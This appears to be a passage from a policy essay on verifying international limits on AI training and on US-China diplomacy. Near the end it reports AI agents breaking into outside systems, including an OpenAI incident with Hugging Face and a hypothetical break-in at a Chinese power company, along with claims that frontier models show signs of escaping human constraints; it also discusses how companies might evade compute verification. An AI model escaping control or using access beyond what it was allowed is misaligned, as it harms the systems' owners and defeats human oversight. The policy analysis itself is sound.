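Suppose Company A's government agrees with a rival country to limit training, and the rival's inspectors want proof. According to Baker and colleagues, the inspectors have to check both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country has no undeclared computing.

Governments would begin with a register of AI chips, which Belfield thinks could be started with reports from six companies. Inspectors could then check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 km. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because networks cause delays. The register would miss chips that were smuggled before it existed.

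Large data centres are hard to hide. If each of Company A's 200,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling, they draw 300 megawatts in total, about as much as 250,000 American homes. Satellites and power companies' records would reveal a data centre of that size. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would draw only 15 megawatts, but would need about 347 days to train Company A's newest model instead of 17. With 1,000 chips, training would take nine and a half years. But those 1,000 hidden chips could immediately run a finished copy of the model if somebody had one, and would provide 2,160 worker-equivalents.

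Next, inspectors would add up the company's computing. At 10^20 operations a second, Company A can perform about 7.8×10^26 operations in 90 days. If power meters showed the chips running at that rate but the company declared only 7×10^26, the undeclared tenth would be enough for half a training run the size of its last one.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could have the company save copies of the model at intervals. They would randomly pick segments of training between those copies, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the company had falsified 1% of the segments, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. However, chips do not always give identical results for the same computation, and a dishonest company might design data to pass the test.

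Training is also difficult to distinguish from ordinary use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let inspectors restrict the speed of connections between chips, because large training runs need chips to exchange far more data than ordinary use does. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, since much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it does when customers use it.

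| What inspectors want to know | Method | How far it works |
|---|---|---|
| Where new chips went | Sales register and random audits | Usable soon if suppliers cooperate |
| Whether a very large data centre exists | Satellites and power records | Usable now |
| Whether a training run was as declared | Network taps, power meters and repeated segments | Needs research and testing |
| Whether small or military clusters are hidden | Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Uncertain |
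| Whether a developer has deleted a model | None | Unsolved |

Barnett explains that deletion is hard to prove because ordinary training scatters many copies of a model across different chips and saved files, and a developer could have taken one before the inspectors arrived. A treaty that prevents a dangerous model from being built is therefore much easier to check than one that requires a country to give it up.

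Experts differ on how soon verification could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says verification is likely to be feasible for many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about verification hardware. They expect determined countries to get around it until researchers have made substantial progress, but think governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies much sooner. However, these methods depend on people, and a government could vet Company A's 430 employees for loyalty far more easily than it could vet 139,000.

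Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Inspections of AI would need limits. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could expose trade secrets and centralise power, and recommend that several parties approve any use of equipment that can switch off chips.

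### Where diplomacy stands

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. Its independent scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that rapid, uncontrolled deployment carries great risks, and called for good global governance, according to Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026). Governments held the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a company. China has also helped set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

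The November essay in Qiushi went further than earlier Chinese statements. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop aims of its own during an intelligence explosion, and that this could threaten human survival. It argued that no single country could control such risks. A post on LessWrong quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

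The proposed remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. Qiushi's companion article *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The essay also argues that export controls destroy the trust needed for joint risk assessment. It is evidence that party theorists take loss of control seriously, but it places no obligations on Chinese laboratories.

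American policy is to cooperate with China on AI accidents but oppose common rules. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The chip rule took effect on 19 November. In Shenzhen that day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

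According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The pledge is useful because it could prevent a software error from starting a war. But a general could satisfy it by approving every recommendation from his AI agents. Bessent also did not define "major", and nobody has explained how either side would check the other's compliance.

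Testing institutes cooperate more closely, mostly among American allies. Ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to form an international network, and Britain and the United States planned to run joint tests and swap staff. China was not a founding member of the network. The exchange Bessent described could let American and Chinese testers compare methods without handing over any models. That would be a modest start on the common standards that every proposed treaty needs.

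The incident channel could be useful sooner. If Company A's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and incident reports under the state laws go to state offices, not to Washington. Congress would have to require developers to report escaped agents to a federal office within hours, even before they know whose systems the agents have entered.
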